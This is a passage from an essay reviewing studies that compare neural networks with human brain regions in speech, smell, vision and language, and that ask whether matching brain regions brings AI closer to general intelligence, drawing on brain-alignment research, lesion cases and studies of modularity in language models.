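Transcribing a phone call tests auditory cortex and the language network together. Alexander Kell and colleagues came closer to testing hearing alone in a 2018 paper in *Neuron*. They trained a network to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 587 words, while music, other voices or everyday sounds played in the background. The network's input was a simulation of the inner ear's signals to the brain, so it started with roughly the same information as a listener.

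People and the network did the same task with the same list of words. The network was about as accurate as people, and the same kinds and levels of noise made the task harder for both. This is one of the fairest comparisons of a network with a sensory region. Its main limits are the short word list and short clips, which leave out most of what listeners do in a conversation.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English speakers with several speech recognisers on recordings of whole sentences. Some recordings had steady noise or pub noise in the background, and in some the speaker wore a face mask. People did better than every system except the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, which beat them in every condition but pub noise.

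*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that current dictation systems have error rates of only 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech. Gemini, GPT-Live and several others did almost as well on whispered speech, with error rates less than one percentage point higher, but four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words.

Some of those losses arose before the audio reached the recogniser. Dictation systems often use a separate program to detect when someone is speaking, and it can discard quiet speech. With such a detector in front of it, one version of Whisper had an error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers. The increase is not evidence of a fault in the recogniser, just as poor hearing with earplugs in is not evidence of a fault in the auditory cortex.

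People keep an advantage over speech recognisers when they know the speaker well. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser adapted to one Czech speaker with slurred speech and a surgical opening in the windpipe. Eight listeners who didn't know the speaker understood essentially nothing. They made 1.18 errors per character of the correct text (the rate can exceed 1 because added characters count as errors). Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.71, and the best of them made 0.42, significantly fewer than the recogniser. That assistant had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. Like recognising a familiar face, understanding a familiar speaker depends on memory as well as perception.

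### Several people talking at once

The LessWrong post rejected speech recognition as a match for the brain because of one task, following one voice among several. A machine had already beaten human listeners at a very restricted version of this task. In 2010, IBM researchers described a system that transcribed two people speaking at once, recorded through a single microphone. Its error rate was 21.6%, compared with 22.3% for human listeners. But the speakers used only short commands from a fixed pattern, such as "place white at D 4 now", and the system knew the pattern. It was also a hand-designed statistical model rather than a neural network.

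Newer systems handle ordinary sentences. *Empowering Whisper as a Joint Multi-Talker and Target-Talker Speech Recognition System* (2024) adapted Whisper to pick out one speaker from a mixture of two or three, after hearing a sample of that speaker's voice. The adapted model beat earlier systems by a large margin on one standard set of mixtures. This is progress since the LessWrong post, but the model wasn't compared with people, so the result doesn't show whether they are still ahead.

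Researchers comparing models with people would also have to decide how the people should listen. In a crowded room, having two ears helps a person separate voices coming from different directions, and the person can also watch the speaker's lips. Playing the mixed voices from one recording is fair in that people and machines get the same sound, but it removes both of these aids, which people normally use. Of the conditions tested in 2024, pub noise was the closest to a crowded room, and it was the only one in which Whisper did not beat human listeners.

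### Describing a smell

Molecules in the air reach the nose and attach to about 400 kinds of receptor. Each kind responds to many molecules, and each molecule activates several kinds. The olfactory bulb, just above the nose, passes this pattern of activity on to the olfactory cortex, which helps identify the smell. The link between these patterns and chemistry isn't obvious, because two molecules with nearly the same structure can smell quite different, and two that look unrelated can smell alike.

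In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a molecule's smell from its structure. The input was a diagram of the molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. The training data came from two perfume and flavour databases, which describe about 5,000 molecules with words such as "creamy" or "grassy".

The researchers then bought 400 molecules that were new to the network and taught a panel of at least 15 people to rate smells with 55 words. Each person rated every molecule twice. The researchers removed molecules that were too weak, contaminated or otherwise unsuitable, which left 323.

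No instrument can measure what something smells like, so Lee and colleagues used the panel's average rating as the right answer. For each molecule, they tested whether the network or a panel member of typical accuracy came closer to that average. The network came closer for 53% of the molecules, compared with 41% for an older method trained on the same data.

The network won on about 171 of the 323 molecules, or 53%, which is best read as a tie because coin tosses would often produce a lead that large. The network did well on "garlic" and "fishy", which usually come from molecules containing sulphur or from a group called amines. It did worst on "musk", which at least five families of molecule can produce.

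Lee and colleagues also built 41 sets of three molecules in which the two with the more similar structures smelled less alike than a pair with less similar structures. The network identified the pair that smelled more alike in half of the sets, and the older method did so in 19%. Guessing would also get about half right, so the network wasn't misled by structure as the older method was, but it still couldn't reliably identify the right pair.

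The scoring also favours a system that predicts averages. People have different smell receptors, partly for genetic reasons, so a panel member who disagrees with the average may be describing their own experience accurately. The network learned from descriptions meant to apply to everyone. Coming closer to the average shows that it is good at predicting how a group will describe a smell, but not that it has a better sense of smell than a member of the group.

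### A molecule is not a sniff

The network in the smell study was given the exact identity of one molecule, while the panel smelled whatever was in the air. The nose and olfactory cortex normally process mixtures, detect faint smells and register when a smell gets stronger. The network can't predict the smell of a mixture or how strong a given amount will seem. Lee and colleagues diluted the samples so that differences in strength would matter less.

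Knowing the molecule did not always help the network, because the panel sometimes smelled an impurity instead. A chemical check of 50 samples found that impurities caused the smell in 15. One sample smelled buttery because it contained diacetyl, a butter flavouring. The network had no information about impurities, so it could be right about the pure molecule and still disagree with the panel. Removing the impurities would probably have improved its score on six of the 50 samples and lowered it on another six.

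The network also predicts smells from molecular structure, which olfactory cortex never does. A person can't smell a new molecule by looking at a diagram of it, and even an expert chemist may guess its smell wrong. The network can make predictions for 500,000 molecules, which would take the panel about 70 person-years to sniff. These predictions are useful to a perfume company, but they make the network more like an expert on smells than an artificial olfactory cortex.

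For faces and speech, people and networks are much closer to a fair match in what they receive, produce and learn from.

| | Faces | Speech | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People receive | Two photographs | A recording | Air carrying a molecule and any impurities |
| The network receives | The same photographs | The same recording | A diagram of the pure molecule |
| Answer | A rating from people, a similarity score from the network | Words from both | Ratings for the same 55 words |
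| The network's training | Often millions of photographs of thousands of people | Up to about 5 million hours of sound for Whisper | About 5,000 described molecules |

Even when a person and a network receive the same input, the brain region being compared receives a different one. The fusiform face area receives signals that earlier visual areas have already processed, whereas a face network starts from pixels. A face network that performs as well as people therefore covers much of the ventral visual stream, not just the face area. A speech recogniser likewise covers several stages, from the ear to the language network. Its low error rate could come from processing the sound well or from guessing the next word well, so Kell's short clips allow a better comparison with auditory cortex than a transcript of a phone call does.

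Training also differs greatly between networks and people. Five million hours is about 570 years of continuous sound. But differences in input matter more because they change the network's task. A fair test of smell would need a sensor that responded to the same air the panel sniffed, including impurities, and a network that used only the sensor's signals.

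## Whether better networks resemble the brain more

A network can do a task well without working as the brain does. Researchers measure the similarity between the two as brain alignment, which is how well a network's activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs. For several years, task performance and alignment seemed to rise together, so a network's success at a task also looked like evidence that it worked like the matching brain region. Since about 2022, that link has weakened for language and reversed for vision.

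### Scoring brain alignment

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the usual method to 43 language models in *The neural architecture of language*. They used recordings from the language networks of people who had read or listened to sentences, and gave the models the same sentences. They then used some of the sentences to fit a regression, which finds the weights that best turn the values of a model's units into the response of one voxel (the small block of tissue that an MRI scan measures). They used those weights to predict the voxel's response to the remaining sentences.

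Suppose a model has two units, A and B, and the regression gives them weights of 1 and ½. The predictions for four held-out sentences might look like this:

| Held-out sentence | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted response (A + ½B) | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the predicted and measured responses is 0.6. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of 1. Researchers estimate the best possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, often by testing how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. If the ceiling here is 0.8, the model's score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. The published score is an average over many voxels and people, usually for the model layer that predicts best.

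Real ceilings are much lower. They were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 in the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the first two, which involved reading. For the first, that means a raw correlation of about 0.32, so the model explained only about 10% of the variation (0.32 squared). The other 90% is treated as noise, which includes anything peculiar to one person's brain if the ceiling comes from comparing people. On the third dataset, from people listening to stories about five minutes long, GPT2-XL scored 32% of the ceiling.

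### Vision: better classifiers, worse matches

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' IT cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a 2025 paper by Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre, describes how much this finding changed vision science. A network trained only to classify objects even predicted the neurons' activity better than one trained directly on the recordings. These results suggested that IT cortex is organised around recognising objects, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by building better classifiers.

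The trend held for some years. One later comparison found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and their IT scores, although the link was weaker among the most accurate networks. Then *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey had looked at many different points in 14 photographs, so the recordings showed which parts of a picture made the neurons fire. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the worse it tended to predict these responses. One network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as another with 84.9%.

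The sample was narrow, with few pictures and 95 neurons, all from patches of IT cortex that respond to faces. But Linsley and colleagues saw the same decline in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that scores networks against brain data.

The 2025 paper puts the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in IT activity, and more accurate ones explained less. The paper also compared hundreds of networks with the five people whom Shankar and colleagues had tested on ImageNet. Of these, 111 networks scored within the human range and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. Yet EVA-02, from 2023, matched IT cortex only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

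The Brain-Score trend lines follow only the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. They show that the closest available match to IT cortex has become worse as accuracy has risen, but they do not show how the match has changed for a typical network.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the most accurate networks use different features from people. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected a network's answer. The closest match came from a network trained to resist adversarial pictures, whose maps captured about half the variation in people's marks. Among more accurate networks, the match got rapidly worse as they relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks.

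But networks can be highly accurate without being less aligned with the brain. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks on ImageNet with an added penalty for using parts of the picture other than the ones people had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. The technique's developers had found that it doesn't reduce accuracy, so the decline in alignment probably results from how engineers train networks rather than from accuracy itself.

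A network can also have high alignment without being able to name anything. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to predict people's brain scans in regions that respond to faces, bodies, words and places. These networks predicted responses to new pictures about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks. This differs from the 2014 result, perhaps because the newer networks were trained on many more pictures and scans. The newer result weakens the argument that a network must learn to recognise objects before it can resemble the visual cortex.

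### Language: an early peak

The first large comparison of language models produced results that resembled the early ones for vision. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks didn't predict brain scores. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

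AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models through training instead of comparing only finished ones. They used eight models from the Pythia family, whose developers saved copies throughout training, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each model against five sets of brain recordings at 34 points between the start of training and 300 billion tokens.

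Alignment barely changed for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at roughly 2 to 8 billion. It levelled off or fell slightly over the rest of training, which was more than 95% of the total. The peak came early by machine learning standards, but it still took well over ten times as much language as a child hears.

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the models' formal linguistic competence with two grammar tests, one of them BLiMP, and their functional competence with six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Brain alignment followed the grammar scores much more closely than the functional scores. Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept growing throughout training.

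This fits the evidence from brain damage and imaging, which links the language network to grammar and not to reasoning. It isn't strong evidence that learning grammar causes the alignment, because any skill the models learned early and then stopped improving at would have followed the same curve. Alignment also began to rise before the grammar scores did, perhaps because the grammar tests only count right and wrong answers and miss gradual progress.

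The best image networks match IT cortex less well than earlier ones did, but a language model's alignment with the brain's language network mostly stays level as the model learns more. This may be because the model keeps a part that resembles the language network and develops other abilities around it.

### Do larger language models match better?

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that larger models matched the brain better, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not. In their finished models, average alignment fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. *Scale matters*, a study in *eLife*, supports the earlier result. It used recordings from 160 electrodes in people with epilepsy listening to a half-hour podcast, and tested models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the activity better up to about 7 billion parameters, after which the scores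 levelled off. The largest model in one family, OPT-66B, did significantly worse than some smaller ones.

The number of units each study compared may explain part of the conflict. A layer of the smallest GPT-Neo model has 768 units, while a layer of OPT-66B has 9,216. More units give the regression more ways to fit the brain data, so a larger model could score higher even if its representation were no more brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore used 128 units from each model, chosen with the same kind of localiser used to find the language network in people.

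But the number of units can't be the whole explanation, because larger models still did better in the *eLife* study when the researchers compressed every model's layers to the same number of values. A reviewer noted that compression seemed to lower the scores of larger models more, and the researchers replied that it may throw away details that vary little but still help to predict brain activity.

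The two methods also keep different information. Compression blends all the units in a layer, so every unit can still contribute, while choosing 128 units leaves the others out. Those 128 are about 4% of the roughly 3,000 units in the layers of Pythia-70M (6 × 512), but only 0.1% of the roughly 131,000 in Pythia-6.9B (32 × 4,096). If a larger model's knowledge of language is spread over more units, a fixed selection would miss more of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that choosing more units hardly changed how the models ranked, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

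Both studies may therefore be right. A larger model as a whole may contain more of the information that the brain uses, while its most language-selective units are no more brain-like than those of a smaller model. The studies also differed in their recordings, since the electrodes tracked brain activity word by word, while most of the Pythia study's data came from slower MRI scans.

Neither study found that alignment keeps rising with size. Kimi K2 is more than 100 times as large as the models at which the *eLife* scores levelled off. There is little reason to think that whatever makes today's models so much more capable than those of 2022 also makes them more like the language network.

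### Reading times

Reading times offer another way to compare models with people. People read unexpected words more slowly, so a model that predicts as people do should assign high surprisal to the words that slow them down. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested this with 17 models from three families. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and from eye tracking of ten people who read newspaper editorials.

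The researchers first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In all three families and for both sets of readers, each larger model helped less than the one before. The larger models did worst on nouns and adjectives, probably because they had memorized facts and phrases that made these words too predictable.

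A second study by Oh and Schuler, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), also used the Pythia models. The models' predictions fitted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, close to where AlKhamissi and colleagues later found that brain alignment peaks. Model size made no consistent difference at that point, but by the end of training, larger models fitted worse. Predictions therefore become too good to match human reading only when a large model is trained on a huge amount of text.

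A newer study suggests that reading times capture only a shallow part of how people process language. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) compared how well n-grams of different lengths predict reading time. N-grams are counts of how often short runs of words occur. A bigram model, for example, predicts each word from the one before it. Reading time was usually most closely related to a word's overall frequency and its bigram probability, and taking more earlier words into account made the match worse.

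They then checked when in training language models behave most like n-grams. The Pythia models did so at almost the same point as they best fit reading times. The pattern was similar in two other model families and a second set of eye-tracking data.

Michaelov and Levy suggest that the eyes move too quickly for readers to use everything they know. On average, people spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. It often has to start preparing before it has worked out how the latest words fit into the sentence.

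The trend is different for slower signals such as the N400, a response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. It is thought to reflect the brain activating the word's meaning. Michaelov and Levy cite work in which stronger models predict the N400 better, even though they predict reading times worse. The poor fit to reading times is therefore good evidence that large models don't predict words as quick readers do, but weak evidence that they are less like the language network.

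### What the scores pick up

A high brain score may also have little to do with language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They focused on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner. Brain activity drifts slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so the regression was often tested on a sentence next to one it had been trained on.

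To see how much this mattered, they built a set of language-free features that recorded only which passage a sentence belonged to and which sentences were near each other. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. In the dataset's two experiments, the features accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL had explained.

When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages rather than random splits, the layers of GPT2-XL that had done best with random splits tended to do worst. Most of the model's remaining success came from the length of each sentence, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words. Sentence structure and the way context changes a word's meaning added a little. At least for that dataset, this undermines the earlier finding of a near-perfect match, and therefore the argument that the brain must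 work as GPT-2 does.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that models with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance. Sentence length and position explain this odd result. Feghhi and colleagues showed that, for the same dataset, an untrained GPT2-XL predicted nothing beyond what those two features already predicted.

AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, took this criticism into account by holding out whole topics from the same dataset. This halved the raw scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more, though untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. This needn't conflict with Feghhi and colleagues' findings, because an untrained model can encode sentence length and word position. The early peak in the Pythia models is unlikely to be due only to random splits, but part of every model's score probably still comes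 from simple features such as sentence length and word position.

Even when the scores reflect language, they may not show that brains and models process it the same way. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But surprisal didn't account for which layers predicted it best, which counts against the idea that models and brains match because both are built for prediction. They may match mainly because both respond to what words mean.

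Models that give similar answers can also differ inside. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with people who had filled in the last word of a sentence. The final predictions of GPT-2 and one of the Pythia models were nearly the same (correlation 0.92), but Pythia built up its prediction gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the last step. A model and a brain could likewise reach the same answers in different ways.

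The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which required models to pass four tests. In one, a model had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. No model passed any of the tests across 146 comparisons.

Even before Jia applied the controls, only 35 of the 414 scores in the prediction test were above zero, surprisingly few given how often other studies find a positive correlation. The recordings or the regression may have been too weak to reveal a real match. In one of the three main datasets, even one person's brain activity failed a similar test when Jia compared it with another person's. Jia's results show that raw scores can easily mislead, but they don't show that the models have nothing in common with the brain.

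### Removing the resemblance

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether brain alignment matters to a language model's skill by removing that alignment. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama) and brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

Merlin and Toneva gave each model a second output to predict the reader's brain activity. Normally, training would adjust the model to improve this prediction. They reversed that adjustment, so the model learned to remove the information the second output was using. They also kept training the model to predict words. They trained a control model the same way but with the scans in scrambled order, so it had no real brain-related information to remove.

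The misaligned models predicted words about as well as the controls. But on more than 200 tests of the linguistic information in their representations, they did worse than the controls more often than they did better. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model needs brain alignment to be good at language. They also trained models to become more aligned, and these did better than the controls in every setting but worse than the original models in some.

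The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2. GPT-2's result narrowly missed statistical significance with the *Harry Potter* scans. With the radio stories, the procedure removed too little alignment to give a consistent result. The losses seemed largest for grammar and meaning, but when Merlin and Toneva averaged across models, no single area of language showed a significant difference.

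The result also has a simpler explanation than the one they give. Word meanings help to predict brain activity, and any language system needs them, whether or not it works like a brain. Removing everything that predicts brain activity would therefore remove much of the information about word meanings. The experiment is good evidence that brains and language models use some of the same information, but it doesn't show that they use it in the same way.

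### Skill without resemblance

A network can be good at a task without resembling the brain. The four EVA networks label photographs more accurately than the people tested, even though they match IT cortex poorly. The networks trained only on brain scans predict the visual cortex well but have never learned to name an object.

Resemblance matters more for a stronger version of the claim, such as the one in Foom, that AI programs and brain regions also have similar patterns of activity. That version fit the early research fairly well, but it describes the most accurate image networks poorly. Language models do show some similarity to brain activity, but part of it comes from features as simple as sentence length.

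Resemblance to the brain also matters when people use a network's result on one task to predict its results on others. Nobody can test a network on everything that IT cortex does. If a network represented pictures almost exactly as IT cortex does, its success at naming objects would be a good reason to expect success on other tasks. Without that similarity, researchers have to test each ability separately. A network that relies on watermarks and backgrounds might fail when those change, although the best networks have performed well on distorted pictures.

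Neuroscientists who want a model of a brain region may be better off with a less capable network. A Pythia model trained on 8 billion tokens matches the brain's language network about as well as the fully trained version does, and one trained on 2 billion predicts how long people spend reading each word better than the fully trained version does.

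## What the comparisons imply about intelligence

Many people care whether AI models match single brain regions because matches might bring machines closer to general intelligence, the ability to learn and do as wide a range of tasks as a person. If models have already matched some of the brain's parts, a machine with general intelligence might need only the remaining parts.

### The argument from parts to the whole

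In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence comes from a set of specialised brain regions working together.
2. AI models already match several of these regions.
3. Similar methods can match the rest.
4. Engineers can link the resulting models so that they work together as the regions do.
5. So general intelligence needs only the remaining parts and the links between them.

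In Millidge's version, 10 to 15 specialised models exchange information constantly, both while acting and while learning. A layer of built-in functions surrounds them, setting goals according to the body's needs and controlling attention and alertness. This layer has few parameters but a lot of influence. The models don't have to match brain regions exactly, as long as no region needs a system of a completely different size or kind. Millidge roughly estimated that a network equivalent to the whole brain would be 10 to 100 times larger than the largest of 2022, and saw no fundamental obstacle to building one.

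The best support for this version is that similar networks, trained in similar ways, have made great progress on sight, hearing and language, which look like very different problems. The same methods will probably work for at least some of the other things the brain does.

Models have matched brain regions only on particular tasks, such as naming objects seen at a glance. A machine assembled from these models could name objects but would lack the rest of sight. A list of what remains to be built therefore has to include the other functions of regions that people already count as done.

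### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. If intelligence needed every one of a fixed set of regions, losing half the cortex this way should be disastrous. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) is a follow-up study of patients who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. Nearly all of them lost the cortex on one side. They were seven years old on average at surgery and took the follow-up tests about five years later.

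Fifty-three patients had IQ scores from before and after. The score changed by less than 15 points (one standard deviation) in 34 of them, fell by at least that much in 11, and rose by at least that much in eight.

Most of the children had low scores before surgery, so these numbers are less remarkable than they sound. Combining the averages for the three kinds of illness gives a mean IQ of about 68 before surgery and 66 after. The removed tissue was diseased, and its seizures may have been disrupting the healthy side. Large drops seemed most common among children with higher initial scores, though this could be due to chance. The study shows that removing a diseased hemisphere usually does little further harm to a child's IQ, but not that a healthy child could lose one with as little effect.

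The results for language are more useful here, because the language network is mostly in the left hemisphere. Among children whose epilepsy came from a brain inflammation called Rasmussen syndrome, those who lost the left hemisphere averaged 69 both before and after surgery on a test of understanding words, where 100 is normal. Those who lost the right went from 85 to 90. The gap existed before the operation, so the disease probably caused it. Scores for naming pictures fell after surgery on either side, but Pulsifer and colleagues describe the group as not aphasic. As after an early stroke, a child's right hemisphere can evidently take over language, so a region's task isn't tied to one piece of tissue.

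Some tasks are harder than others for the brain to move to a different region. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* describes people who had lost visual cortex on one side in childhood. They were worse than healthy people at recognising faces and objects but not at recognising words. One explanation is that reading normally relies on one hemisphere, while faces and objects need both.

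Brain scans support the picture of specialised networks joined by links. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had a hemispherectomy in childhood. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks, with more communication between them than in other people. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found a similar increase in a high-functioning man who had lost most of one hemisphere after a stroke in adulthood. The extra communication may be how these brains compensate, or it may be a side effect of the injury. Both remain possible because the studies measured only whether activity in different networks rose and fell together while people rested.

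None of these patients entirely lacked a type of brain region. Most regions have a counterpart in the other hemisphere, so a person with one hemisphere still has one copy of them. To test whether intelligence can survive without a region, researchers need to study people who have no copy of it.

### Living without a cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) found that every well-studied case had problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with thinking, such as late language and poor results at school. Popular accounts often present these people as nearly normal, which Fiez and Stoodley call a "neuromyth".

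The best-known case is a Chinese woman who was 24 when doctors discovered she had no cerebellum. According to the case report quoted in ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*, she stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She never went to school. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports on a woman of 26, probably the same person. She judged time poorly and showed no associative motor learning, the kind of learning that makes a person blink at a sound that signals a puff of air.

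Only eleven living people without a cerebellum were known in 2018, and the evidence about their abilities is thin and inconsistent. A woman who never went to school may also do badly on a test for reasons other than her missing cerebellum. Still, the cases show that people can walk, talk and live with their families without a cerebellum, which normally contains more than half of the brain's neurons, though they learn to do much of this late and do it less well.

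The cerebellum doesn't fit easily into a checklist that pairs each region with a task. Damage to it causes clumsy movement rather than paralysis, and poorly timed speech rather than aphasia. Fiez and Stoodley think that it makes the use of language knowledge faster, smoother and easier to learn, but doesn't store that knowledge. They suggest that it may be the cortex's main "learning machine", which would help to explain how people learn from so few examples. This idea is speculative, but if it is right, engineers could build a model that matches every ability on the checklist and still lacks something that makes people quick to acquire new ones.

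### The network for hard problems

The multiple-demand network also doesn't fit the checklist. It is a set of areas mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, and it responds more to hard problems than easy ones, whether they involve space, words or numbers. It supports attention, working memory and control over one's own thinking. People's activity in this network is related to their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

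If one brain network helps with most hard tasks, the parts of the brain don't contribute equally to intelligence. Even a very good model of face recognition, for example, is little help with a new kind of puzzle. If the brain had 12 parts and models had matched nine, they wouldn't necessarily be three-quarters of the way to general intelligence, because nearly all of the difficulty could lie in the other three.

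The regions compared with models so far are also a biased sample. Researchers chose regions with tasks that are easy to define and score, such as naming an object or matching two faces. Nobody can write a short test that captures the work of the multiple-demand network, because it has no characteristic input or output. Success with the visual cortex is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the brain will be as easy to match.

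Since critics first called language models fluent but shallow, the models have improved most at reasoning, without anyone building a separate model of the multiple-demand network. A language model may therefore not correspond to a single part of the brain.

### Is a language model one part?

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) searched 18 language models for a language network, using the same localiser that finds one in people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 items long, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. These units also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations and computer code, as the brain's language network does.

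AlKhamissi and colleagues then disabled the selected units in ten of the models. With 1% of its units disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with fragments of "fox" and "fool". When the same number of random units were disabled instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling the selected units considerably lowered grammar scores even when they made up as few as one in 800 of a model's units, while disabling random units barely changed the scores.

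The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched ten models for counterparts of the multiple-demand network and of the network that people use to understand other minds. Disabling the units they found had the expected effect on reasoning in only three models and on understanding minds in only four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more clearly divided.

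In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can do a task even when everything outside them is disabled. In five models, they found circuits for five tasks involving grammar or word meaning and five involving reasoning or knowledge. The two sets of circuits overlapped little, as one would expect if models separated language from thought. But the circuits for different language tasks also overlapped little, so there was no single language circuit. The separation was clearer when they tested circuits on tasks other than their own. Circuits for language tasks did other language tasks better than they did reasoning tasks.

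Hanna and colleagues also warn against disabling units by setting their activity to zero. Units are seldom at zero in normal use, so this can harm a model whether or not the units matter for the task. The localiser picks units that are unusually active during sentences, so setting them to zero probably disturbs the model more than zeroing random units. That could exaggerate the contrast AlKhamissi and colleagues found.

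The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance to the answer as

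importance = (activity on the first version − activity on the second version) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and gave them the activity they would have had on the other version of the question, which avoids the problem with zeros. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Changing the language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else.

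This looks like the pattern in severe aphasia, in which people lose grammar but can still calculate. But the method can miss neurons that all tasks share. If a neuron does the same thing for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, such as recognising that the input is a sum, its difference is zero and the method treats it as unimportant. The model uses Han and colleagues' "language neurons" to choose between answers such as "man" and "men", but not necessarily to read a question.

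AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models without their language-selective units couldn't do any task given in words. The apparent conflict with evidence from aphasia is probably due to how problems are presented. A person with severe aphasia can be given a puzzle in digits or patterns, but a text-only model receives every problem through the same input and can't solve any of them if it can't read that input.

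Even within one area, Han and colleagues found an average overlap of only 12.9% between the most important neurons for different tasks, compared with 3.0% between areas. The neurons for the four areas were mostly in the same layers, so these models have no separate regions in the anatomical sense. Physical and social reasoning were less distinct than the other two areas. Changing the physical-reasoning neurons reduced accuracy by 16.0% within the area and 4.1% outside it, while changing the social-reasoning neurons reduced it by 7.9% and 2.0%. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found in 20 models that units for understanding other minds also contribute to working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which is unsurprising because conversation requires both.

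A language model is therefore more like a loosely divided system than like one brain region. People who match it with the language network are comparing a whole with a part. The partial separation helps Millidge's argument in one way, because it suggests that specialised parts can form during training without anyone designing them or the links between them. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the much weaker GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The finer divisions may therefore appear only once a model can do the tasks.

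### One model for many tasks

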